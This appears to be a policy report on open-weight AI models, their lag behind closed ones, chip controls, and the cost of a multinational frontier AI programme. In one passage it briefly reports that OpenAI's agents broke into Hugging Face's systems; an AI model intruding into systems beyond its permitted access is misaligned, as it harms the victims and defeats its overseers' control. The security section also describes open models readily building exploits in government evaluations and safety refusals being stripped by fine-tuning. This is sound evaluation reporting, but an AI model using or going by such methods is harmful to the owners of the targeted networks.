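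Everything here depends on preparation. A ministry that had saved the weights but bought no servers would have had nothing to run on Monday.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Measurements published in 2026 put the best open-weight models two to eight months behind the best closed ones. Most give the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model matching it.

The most recent estimate is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compares old and new models on a single index from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November. It grew even though the model had not changed, because the lag increases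 by a day for every day without a better open model.

In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) fitted a trend line to scores on one Artificial Analysis index and found that the gap between open-weight and closed models would close around 3 December. The company doubted this result and repeated the analysis on 18 tests, where open-weight models lagged by an average of just under five months.

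Epoch AI averages the lag over time instead of measuring it from one release. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the closed leader was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is generous to open models because the scores are uncertain, and Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. When Epoch instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be strictly higher than the closed leader's, the average lag rose to six months.

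Public tests probably flatter open models. Epoch notes that they tend to do worse on private ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the published tests. CAISI included two sets of unpublished problems when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 in May 2026, and found a lag of about eight months. CAISI also has the job of advancing American leadership in AI, so it has some interest in a large gap, but results from elsewhere point the same way. Amazon (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 78 to 71 on a common coding benchmark and lost to it by 59 to 85 on tasks that Amazon had kept private. (Amazon invests in Anthropic and competes with Kimi, so it is not neutral either.)

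The lags also differ in cybersecurity. The UK institute gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. GLM-5.2 trailed by about four months on the tasks and seven on the networks, where a model has to carry out a long plan without help. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured lags of six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3's cybersecurity lag at six to seven months.

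| Who measured it, and when | What they measured | Lag of the open model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open models since January 2023, many tests combined | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4, including unpublished problems | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
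| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, many tests combined | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, many tests combined | 6 months |

The Blueprint for multinational AI development, by Abecassis and colleagues, gives two different figures for how far open models lag behind closed ones. In one place it says that some open models nearly match closed ones "in certain capabilities", with a three-month lag. A table comparing national strategies puts the lag at more than six months and uses it as a reason not to rely on open models. The three-month figure links to Epoch's October 2025 average, which covers general capability and uses the generous test. A stricter test, private problems or a focus on a particular skill can easily produce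 a figure above six months. Both figures are defensible, but the larger one makes the Blueprint's case for building a new model look stronger.

The table does not show the gap steadily closing. Epoch's average rose from three months to four, while the British figure for cybersecurity fell. The actual gap is also larger than any of these figures, because laboratories have stronger unreleased models that nobody outside can test.

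A government choosing a backup model should probably pay less attention to how many months it trails the leading models than to how well it performs the government's own tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes its main index as mostly text-based and in English, with other languages tested separately, so a model near the top of that index might still write poor Estonian.

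### Depending on China instead

The four strongest open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' list in November 2026 came from the Chinese companies Moonshot, Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.ai. ORF Middle East, a think tank, concludes that buyers are choosing "between two kinds of dependencies" when they pick closed American models or open Chinese ones.

A ministry that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep it, but depends on China for the next version. Companies such as Z.ai, which had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, may decide they can earn more by keeping their best models private. According to Epoch's data, Alibaba already did this in spring 2026 with Qwen 3.6 Plus, which it offered only through an online interface. The Chinese government, which has intervened in the industry before, could also forbid the export of weights. In April 2026 its planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2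 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from Beijing to Singapore.

Running a Chinese model locally removes much of the surveillance risk. An agent with internet access could still leak data, so a ministry has to control what the agent connects to. Running the model locally does not remove hidden flaws, which ORF Middle East points out could include bias as well as backdoors.

The other remaining risk is pressure from the United States. ORF Middle East expects US trade and security agencies to scrutinise foreign organisations that rely on Chinese weights, as they scrutinised buyers of Huawei telecoms equipment. A country that adopted a Chinese model to protect itself from American pressure might therefore face more of it.

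States that want to avoid Chinese models have other choices, which improved in late 2026. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scores 31 on Artificial Analysis' index, one point below GLM-5.3. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. According to TrustList's *Ergo launch*, it comes under Amazon's own licence and cannot read images, including scanned letters. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a report that Amazon optimised it for its own chips, which may make it awkward to run on others at first. The best model on the list from outside the United States and China is France's Mistral Large 4, at 26.

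Even an American open-weight model offers some protection against an American cut-off, because the US government cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded. A country could store one American, one Chinese and one French model for the price of some disks, but it would still depend on developers choosing to publish them.

### American controls on chips and distillation

The United States can slow the supply of Chinese open-weight models by limiting their developers' access to computing power, without restricting the people who use the models. Chinese developers cannot freely import the best Nvidia chips, but they have been able to rent them in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues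 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. If its models arrive two months behind the frontier and it releases one every six months, a foreign user would be five months behind on average and eight at worst. With yearly releases, the user would be eight months behind on average and fourteen at worst. The estimate for yearly releases is optimistic, because a company short of chips would probably also start further behind.

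The same report names a crackdown on distillation as another threat. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers from scratch, and it can pass on reasoning and coding skills as well as facts. Owners of closed models can resist by finding and shutting down accounts that behave like data collectors, or by hiding the model's reasoning.

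Nobody outside the companies knows how much Chinese models depend on distillation. If they depend on it heavily, effective controls on it would leave everyone who uses these models further behind the leading ones, including governments that have no quarrel with the United States. Other developers might make up some of the difference, since the controls would not affect Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.ai equally, and American companies have started to publish strong weights again. Still, the United States has some control over how good the next Chinese model will be, which matters to any state that keeps one as insurance against American restrictions.

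### Attackers can download the weights too

The main security argument against publishing weights is that criminals and hostile states get them on the same day as everyone else. A company that hosts its own model can monitor use, ban accounts, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. The UK institute points out that publishing the weights permanently gives up these options. Training the model to refuse requests does not replace them, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals by further training or by editing the weights.

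Attackers would often have no refusals to get around. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software. Kimi K3 did not refuse such work either, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, though the network had weak defences and nobody monitoring it. On a harder test of 41 tasks, which involved attacking the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best closed models did so in 20 tasks on average.

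Epoch's Firefox experiment with GLM 5.3 shows a more practical danger. Firefox's developers publish fixes to its code before users receive the update. The model used these fixes to identify the flaws and write attacks on browsers that had not yet been updated. An organisation that takes a month to install updates is exposed to such attacks for that month.

Supporters of open release answer that defenders need the same tools as attackers. *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023), addressed to the European Parliament by LAION, a German non-profit that publishes AI datasets, argues that outsiders can audit open models and that organisations can adapt them without handing sensitive data to a supplier. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2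 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a hospital cannot change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can.

Who is right depends partly on how capable the model is. A model that can only write letters and fix ordinary code adds little danger and brings a smaller state large benefits. With models like Kimi K3, organisations with neglected networks are most at risk, and they can reduce that risk by installing updates and watching for intruders. Closed models also give defenders a head start, which the UK institute describes as four to seven months to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

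But only defenders with access to the closed models get that head start. The foreign partners who lost access to Mythos 5 in June 2026 temporarily lost the head start too. Defenders in a country without access may first get a tool that strong when an open model is released, and attackers get it at the same time. Smaller states therefore have more reason than most both to favour open release and to fear it.

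This reply is much weaker for biological weapons, because a software company can send out a fix in days but a country cannot do the same for a new pathogen. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions about biology more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. It did not check whether the answers were correct, so the finding does not show that the model could help someone make a weapon. If a model answered such questions readily and correctly, there would be a strong case for keeping it private, even if most of its users were honest.

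So far, governments have mostly let open-weight developers decide for themselves whether to release their models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, and The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary review of new models does not appear to cover open ones. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay was a sensible precaution, but two weeks is short given that nobody can reverse the release.

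GPT-6 Astra, which beat the UK institute's hardest simulated network, was in use by September 2026. If open models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, one could match it in the spring of 2027, though the UK institute warns that past lags do not show whether open models will repeat the latest jumps. If one does match GPT-6 Astra, its developer will face a harder decision about whether to publish it. A shared international programme that had reached the frontier would face that decision earlier.

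## Whether pooled money, chips and researchers can reach the frontier

Open-weight models protect a country only as long as someone else keeps publishing good ones. The members of a joint programme would train their own. Whether they could match the best American models depends first on the cost, and published estimates of that cost vary widely.

### How members would split the bill

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* summarises the Blueprint for multinational AI development on the OECD's AI policy site. It compares training a model to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Members would train the model together, and each would run its own copies.

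In the simplest case, members split the cost of development equally:

cost per member = F/n + c × q

Here F is the yearly cost of development, n is the number of members, c is the yearly cost of serving one user, and q is the number of users in that country.

Suppose development costs $10 billion a year and serving each user costs $20. Alone, a country with 80 million users would pay $11.6 billion a year and a country with 5 million would pay $10.1 billion. If they joined a group of ten that split the development cost equally, they would pay $2.6 billion and $1.1 billion. The smaller country would then pay $220 per user, while the larger one would pay $32.50. If the ten countries had 400 million users in total and split the development cost by number of users instead, each would pay $45 per user. Abecassis and colleagues point to CERN, where members contribute in proportion to their means,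 and suggest that access to the models could depend on what each member contributes.

Pooling saves so much that a badly run programme could still be worth joining. If ten governments wasted half of everything they spent, each would pay $2 billion a year for development that would cost it $10 billion alone. Most of the saving comes from the first few members. Without waste, adding a second country saves the first $5 billion a year, while adding a tenth saves each of the other nine about $110 million.

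The members have to pay F every year because the frontier keeps moving. F covers failed experiments and researchers' salaries as well as the training run that produces the final model. The dispute about feasibility is mostly about how large F is.

### The Blueprint's estimate

Abecassis and colleagues argued in November 2025 that a group of mid-sized economies could afford to reach the frontier. They started with the estimated cost of training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, which was $480 million, including hardware and electricity but not salaries. The cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, so they projected that a leading run would cost $6.6 billion in 2028. They also projected that the cost of a leading training cluster would grow 1.9-fold a year, from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028.

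The Blueprint warns that its cost projections are unreliable and cites much higher ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted training runs of $5–10 billion by 2026, compared with $1.15 billion on the Blueprint's trend.

The EU had already committed over €20 billion to AI computing, including Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 AI chips, and five planned "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027.

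The Blueprint's best-known figure is that 87 of the world's 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues took the list from Google Scholar researchers with the label "machine learning" and counted anyone who met either condition. A Canadian who moved to California twenty years ago therefore counts, as does someone from a country that would never join the programme. The figure measures how many leading researchers have some tie to a third country, but not how many would move back.

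Citations also measure published work, and the leading companies no longer publish their best methods. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would therefore hire mostly their former employees. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) calls this "somewhat legal industrial espionage". He expects it to become less useful as companies divide their secrets among smaller teams.

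Abecassis and colleagues note that most training data is already public. Members could jointly fund the expensive part, which is paying experts to write and grade examples. They could also offer records from their own industries and public bodies that American companies can't easily get. These records would help most with specialised models, for instance in medicine or manufacturing, and less with general ability.

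### The price of a whole programme

Leicht published *The Moonshot* in June 2026, days after the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable 5. He estimated that a competitive programme would cost about $500 billion over four years. He intended the essay to be read by supporters as a plan and by sceptics as proof that such a programme will never happen. He prefers to negotiate access to American models for as long as that works.

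He assumes the programme would need about as much compute as one major American laboratory has scheduled for the same years. It would serve fewer customers but have more research to catch up on. That comes to about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, the successors to the H100, and 5–6 gigawatts of power.

| Item in Leicht's estimate | Cost over the programme |
|---|---|
| 3 million chips and the data centres to house them | $275–300 billion |
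| Compensation and subsidies to limit political opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying roughly half of the members' existing AI industry | $25 billion |
| Rented chips and existing supercomputers, until the new data centres open | $25 billion |
| Power generation and grid improvements | $10 billion |
| Electricity | $3 billion |
| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
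| **Total** | **$486–511 billion** |

The staff budget would pay for seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 other technical employees. It also includes at least $10 billion to replace the shares recruits would forfeit by leaving American firms. The political budget would fund cheaper electricity for industry, payments to regions that host data centres, and direct payments to people the project harms.

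Leicht says his hardware figures could be off by a lot, and some of the smaller items don't add up. He budgets $10 billion for the 150 senior researchers, but at the salaries he gives, $5–8 million a year, they would cost $3–5 billion. His $3 billion for electricity looks too low, because running 5.5 gigawatts around the clock at $60 per megawatt-hour costs about $2.9 billion a year. Neither error matters much, because chips and data centres make up almost three-fifths of the total.

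In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht estimated that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the project's cost. At that rate, a programme starting in December 2026 would cost about $600 billion.

### Why one estimate is so much larger

The Blueprint's figures cover one training run ($6.6 billion) and the hardware for one cluster ($20.6 billion). The Blueprint says in a note that these are not annual budgets and that a leading laboratory may undertake several such projects a year. Leicht prices everything an organisation needs to remain competitive for four years. The chips and data centres in his estimate would alone cost as much as 13 or 14 of the Blueprint's clusters.

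Most of the time, that hardware would test ideas, train unreleased versions, and run AI agents for the programme's own researchers instead of training the final model. At 40% of peak speed, 3 million Blackwell chips perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about ten hours, though no real training run would spread so neatly over that many chips. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer operations than that to train.

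American companies' spending is much closer to Leicht's figure. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites the company's stock-market filing, in which Anthropic expects to incur about $448 billion of spending commitments before the end of 2030, mostly for infrastructure. Its current compute spending is lower, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). Leicht's programme would spend three times that each year, partly because it would buy chips outright, while Anthropic rents many of its chips and spreads the cost over time. If Anthropic's spending keeps growing fourfold a year, it will overtake the programme's annual average within twelve months.

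Anthropic also has revenue from customers. Its annualised revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, and OpenAI's was over $40 billion in August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026). Even so, Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter. A shared programme would have almost no revenue for its first years, and Leicht expects governments to keep subsidising it after it has a good model.

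The EU's €20 billion would roughly cover the Blueprint's 2028 cluster, but it is only about a twentieth of Leicht's budget. The five gigafactories would hold about a sixth as many chips as he wants. European governments have therefore committed enough money to train a large model, but far from enough to run a laboratory like Anthropic.

The members could afford more. Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founding members. Together they produce about $25 trillion a year, so $125 billion a year would be half a percent of their output. Leicht compares the total to Germany's past special debt packages, but here a finance ministry would be borrowing for a product that has no proven customers and might fail completely.

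Money would not guarantee success either. Both Leicht and the Blueprint cite Meta, which had plenty of chips and still struggled to reach the frontier. Leicht adds that xAI built one of the world's largest clusters and now rents it to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

### Whether better methods can replace scale

Abecassis and colleagues don't think the programme has to match American spending. They propose many small exploratory projects and a few large training runs, focused on reasoning and reliability, where adding more compute may not be enough. They point out that China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral came fairly close to the frontier at lower cost.

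New evidence for this view came from Anthropic on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, wrote that the growth in capabilities in recent years had come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of building and training models. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute involved.

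A run of that size is well within Europe's means. It would take about 70 million H100 chip-hours, which would cost $210 million at a rental price of $3 an hour. If Jupiter's chips are about as fast as H100s, the machine could do it in four months, and one gigafactory could do it in one month. The Blueprint projected that a leading run in 2026 would cost $1.15 billion, which may be an overestimate for a single run.

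But "most" allows exceptions. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic could have used more compute for Mythos and Fable, its most capable models, without contradicting the statement. He guesses that the first Fable 5 used 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would still cost only about $630 million at the same rental price.

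A team in Europe could afford such a run but would not know how to get the same result from it. Anthropic keeps its methods secret, and it found them by running huge numbers of experiments, which also need chips. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the progress in AI but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes growth in compute as the key to AI progress and better methods as one of several other important factors. These views differ less than they seem to if much of the extra compute goes into finding better methods.

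We can put rough numbers on this with a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which appears in Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. It assumes that:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

A programme that matched Anthropic in the number and quality of its researchers but had a tenth of the research compute would progress 35% as fast through its own work. That is more than a tenth, which supports the hope expressed in the Blueprint that clever people can make up for some missing hardware. But the programme would still fall behind unless it could copy the rest of the leader's advances.

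Small experiments can also mislead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many methods help far more in large training runs than in small ones. In his invented example, a technique saves 10% of the compute for a small model but makes a very large one four times as efficient. A team with only enough compute for small tests might try the technique, see almost no benefit and drop it.

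The Blueprint's reliance on finding new methods also fits badly with open research. If the programme published a much better way to train models, American companies could apply it within weeks on far more chips, and they would gain the most from any method that works best at large scale. Abecassis and colleagues seem to expect this, since they note that frontier developers rely on trade secrets more than patents and suggest sharing findings among members. A programme that took this advice would withhold its findings from almost everyone outside its membership.

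Leicht thinks it is reasonable to fund some work on new methods but unwise to base the whole effort on them. If a cheaper approach exists, he thinks a company with thousands of researchers and unlimited chips will probably find it first. That seems right for improvements to current methods, but less certain for approaches that a profitable company has little reason to try. A government could fund those, but it would have to do so without knowing whether they would work.

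### Why cheaper AI doesn't close the gap

Whatever the leaders can do today will soon cost very little. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest price at which any model reached a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

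The exact rate is uncertain. Prices fell faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than for games (7- to 10-fold), and faster just after a model first reached a given score than two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. These figures are based on the prices customers pay, and some companies may be selling below cost.

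Falling prices help a country that wants to use AI much more than one that wants to catch up with the leaders, because the leaders benefit too. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies keep making each level of performance cheaper themselves.

A simple model shows why the gap can last. Suppose the cost of developing a given level of AI falls by a constant factor g each year, and that leader and follower get equal value for their money. Then:

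follower's lag in years = ln(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ ln(g)

If g is 13, a follower with a thirteenth of the leader's budget stays one year behind, and one with a third of the budget stays about five months behind. Neither follower catches up, although both improve very quickly. If the leader's budget also grows fourfold a year while the follower's stays the same, the lag grows by about six and a half months every year.

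A value of 13 for g is probably too high, because Roodman and Bye measured the cost of running models, and the cost of developing them may fall more slowly. If g were only 4, a follower with a thirteenth of the leader's budget would be almost two years behind. The calculation also leaves out copying. A follower that can study published papers and query the leader's models avoids repeating many of the leader's failed experiments, which is one reason Chinese developers have stayed within months of companies with far more chips.

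A follower also can't copy models that the leaders don't release. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

### AI agents that do AI research

Leading developers now use their own models to build the next ones. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's systems, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A recurring test measures how much Claude can speed up a small training program, a task on which a skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. Claude's average rose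 from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave agents the open AI safety problem of training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and recovered 23% of the performance that weak supervision normally loses. The agents recovered 97%, using about $18,000 of compute. Humans had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

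A company with the best agents can therefore improve them faster, and it can use a new one for months before anyone else. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Using the staff's estimate in Greenblatt's formula, a programme with a tenth of Anthropic's research compute and no AI agents would progress about a sixth as fast as Anthropic.

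A programme could at least download open-weight agents, so it would not have to work without any. Its tools would then be a few months old, which is a much smaller handicap than having none. But it would need better tools to catch up, and the companies that own them can refuse to sell. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. He sets aside $3 billion to buy access elsewhere, perhaps from OpenAI, until the programme has its own agents.

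Estimates differ on how much the agents speed up research. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that they made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because experiments still have to wait for chips. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR estimated that AI accounted for 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below 50%, arguing that the company had also added a lot of research compute. A shared programme would start with less help from AI and less compute, so it would be at a disadvantage whoever is right.

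### A programme that runs on American chips

Abecassis and colleagues note that access to computing power means, in practice, access to "U.S.-produced GPUs", and their plan assumes that members can keep buying them. Ending this dependence would require a parallel investment in chipmaking, which neither the Blueprint nor Leicht includes in the costs. The Blueprint does call for the programme to own its data centres and keep them in member countries, because a foreign owner could tamper with a model or shut it down.

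Switching chip suppliers would not help much. Google and Amazon design alternatives to Nvidia's chips, but both companies are American. Chinese chips are available only in much smaller quantities. Huawei's new AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The number of chips is less of an obstacle than it first appears. Leicht's four-year order of 3 million chips would equal roughly 7 million H100s. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Broadcom could fill the whole order in less than a year, though the programme would have to outbid customers who have already reserved most of Broadcom's output.

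The US government could forbid the sale. Leicht doubts that officials who judged Fable too dangerous for foreigners would let them buy the hardware to build their own version. His main hope is Nvidia, which has influence in Washington and wants more customers so that it relies less on a few giant ones.

In case that fails, Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If the United States blocked chip sales to the members, they would withhold what American chip companies need from them. Europe's strongest leverage is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The members could also withhold raw materials and, if South Korea joined, memory chips. Leicht thinks this could work because the members would ask for very little, only that the United States keep selling, and because many American officials might consider the project too hopeless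 to be worth a fight.

The timing favours the United States, however. A new programme has no stock of chips, so a US embargo would stop it immediately. ASML's machines keep printing circuits for years after delivery, so withholding new ones would slow the expansion of chip factories without reducing their current production, though withholding repairs and spare parts would hurt sooner. Withholding memory would work much faster, because every AI processor needs it, but Leicht himself doubts that South Korea or Japan would reliably join.

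Europe would also hurt itself, because TSMC in Taiwan uses ASML's machines to make the chips that the programme wants to buy. ASML builds its light sources in San Diego, where an American government could block their supply. Washington could also retaliate with tariffs, or by withholding intelligence from Ukraine, as it did in March 2025.

The shield might still deter a half-hearted embargo, since Nvidia would lobby hard against a dispute that threatened its own supplies. It would be much weaker as soon as the programme started to succeed, because American security agencies would then take the programme seriously. Members could reduce the risk by buying as many chips as possible early, though the stockpile would be outdated in perhaps two or three years.

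### Whether a fast follower is worth having

If the frontier is out of reach, a programme could aim to stay a few months behind it, which is much cheaper. Jupiter could repeat the final training run of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in about a week, going by Epoch AI's compute estimate. The experiments and staff would cost far more than that run, but probably not hundreds of billions.

Leicht thinks governments should not pay for a public programme that only follows the leader. If the United States tightly restricts its best models and they decide economic and military contests, a second-best model would not help, and a follower could not see what it was supposed to imitate. If the United States keeps selling access, a country is, in his view, better off buying it and spending the money it saves on using AI well.

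Abecassis and colleagues are also sceptical of following the leaders, for partly different reasons. The leaders earn profits they can reinvest, while a follower needs a subsidy every year, and every company that uses the follower's models works slightly less efficiently than foreign competitors. But they argue that a partnership that misses the frontier would still leave its members with better researchers, data and infrastructure, and more bargaining power.

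Leicht's argument holds if a government knows which of his two futures it will face. In June 2026, the United States sold access freely, withdrew it without warning, and restored most of it within three weeks. A country that expects more such changes can use a six-month-old model as a backup, much as a hospital keeps a diesel generator even though the grid is cheaper and nearly always on. The model could also help the country negotiate better terms for access, because a supplier may charge less to a customer who can leave.

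Some of Leicht's own claims also count against the all-or-nothing view. He expects the programme's first model to be a few months behind the frontier, and a frontier model to take about two years if things go well. The programme would therefore be a fast follower for most of that time. He also concedes that followers weaken American leverage a little and give governments secure models for work that doesn't need a frontier model. He would like to see private followers succeed.

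Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough for a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. Such models would be good enough for most office work, but not for cybersecurity. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, while GPT-6 Astra, which came only about three months later, beat it. A country three months behind would have had to defend itself without that ability against attackers who might have it.

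A more awkward objection is that fast followers already exist and give their models away. A publicly funded follower would have to offer something that Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon don't. It could let members inspect how it trains its models, give their languages more attention, and promise to keep publishing when a company might stop. That promise would matter little while good open-weight models appear every few weeks, but much more if American chip controls slowed the Chinese developers or governments stopped companies from publishing models with dangerous abilities. However, a follower that started only then would need a year or more to produce anything useful.

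## What shared and public AI programmes have produced so far

No group of governments has attempted anything like the programme that Leicht estimated would cost $500 billion. But since 2022 researchers have built several shared models on public supercomputers, and the EU, Japan and South Korea have started larger efforts. Most of these teams were not trying to build frontier models, so their results are better evidence of what pooling modest resources produces than of what a huge programme could do.

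### BLOOM, a model by a thousand volunteers

The BigScience Workshop is the oldest and most international of these programmes. Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing AI models, started it in 2021 to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced in 2020. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) report in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* that over 1,000 people from 66 countries and 250 organisations took part. The French government gave the workshop about €3 million worth of subsidised time on its Jean Zay supercomputer.

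BigScience released BLOOM in July 2022. It had 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3, and covered 46 human languages. But GPT-3, the model it was meant to match, was already two years old. OpenAI had since trained newer versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions, and it released ChatGPT that November. When Stanford researchers compared 30 models later in 2022, BLOOM scored far below the best of them.

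The workshop had more lasting effects on people and tools. Its contributors took code and techniques to other organisations, including Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, and Hugging Face used what it had learned to improve its software. Companies got much of the benefit, although France had paid for the computing.

### Who decides in an open project

BigScience divided its volunteers into working groups for data, modelling and other tasks. Hugging Face had between 12 and 45 employees working full-time on the project, and only they dealt with the supercomputer's administrators. The company's chief science officer had the final say. Even so, a developer from EleutherAI, another open-model group, thought the project had too much committee work and told interviewers that this "was not a great way to govern a research project".

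Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects and found five ways of running one.

| Who runs the project | Examples | Who decides how to train the model |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Llama (Meta), SmolLM (Hugging Face) | The company |
| One research institute | SEA-LION (AI Singapore), OLMo (Ai2, in the US) | The institute, with some influence from partners and donors |
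| Several institutes | OpenGPT-X (Germany) | The partners, under a grant agreement |
| A non-profit with volunteers | Pythia (EleutherAI), Bielik (Poland), Aya (Cohere's non-profit arm) | A core team |
| A company with volunteers | BLOOM | Working groups, but the company has the last word |

In the cases the study describes, outsiders mostly help with data and testing while a core team controls the training, though the study does not count how often outsiders make decisions. Bielik's online community has about 3,500 passive members and 100 active ones, who built tools for collecting data and gave over 60,000 answers to surveys on toxic text. The founders make the critical decisions about training. One Bielik developer said that few people in Poland had the necessary expertise, and that involving 300 people in a training run would not work well anyway.

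Aya gave its volunteers more freedom to choose how much to lead, though Cohere's team still set the structure and deadlines. More than 3,000 people contributed, many of them speakers of languages that AI developers had neglected.

Training decisions stay with a small group because a bad one can waste weeks of computing, whereas a volunteer can fix one entry in a dataset without affecting the others. After the release, outsiders can change their own copy of the model however they like. A government that joined such a project informally would therefore gain a model it could adapt, but little influence over the next one. OpenGPT-X looks like a more useful precedent for states because its ten German partners had roles defined in writing, though such agreements can be slow to change.

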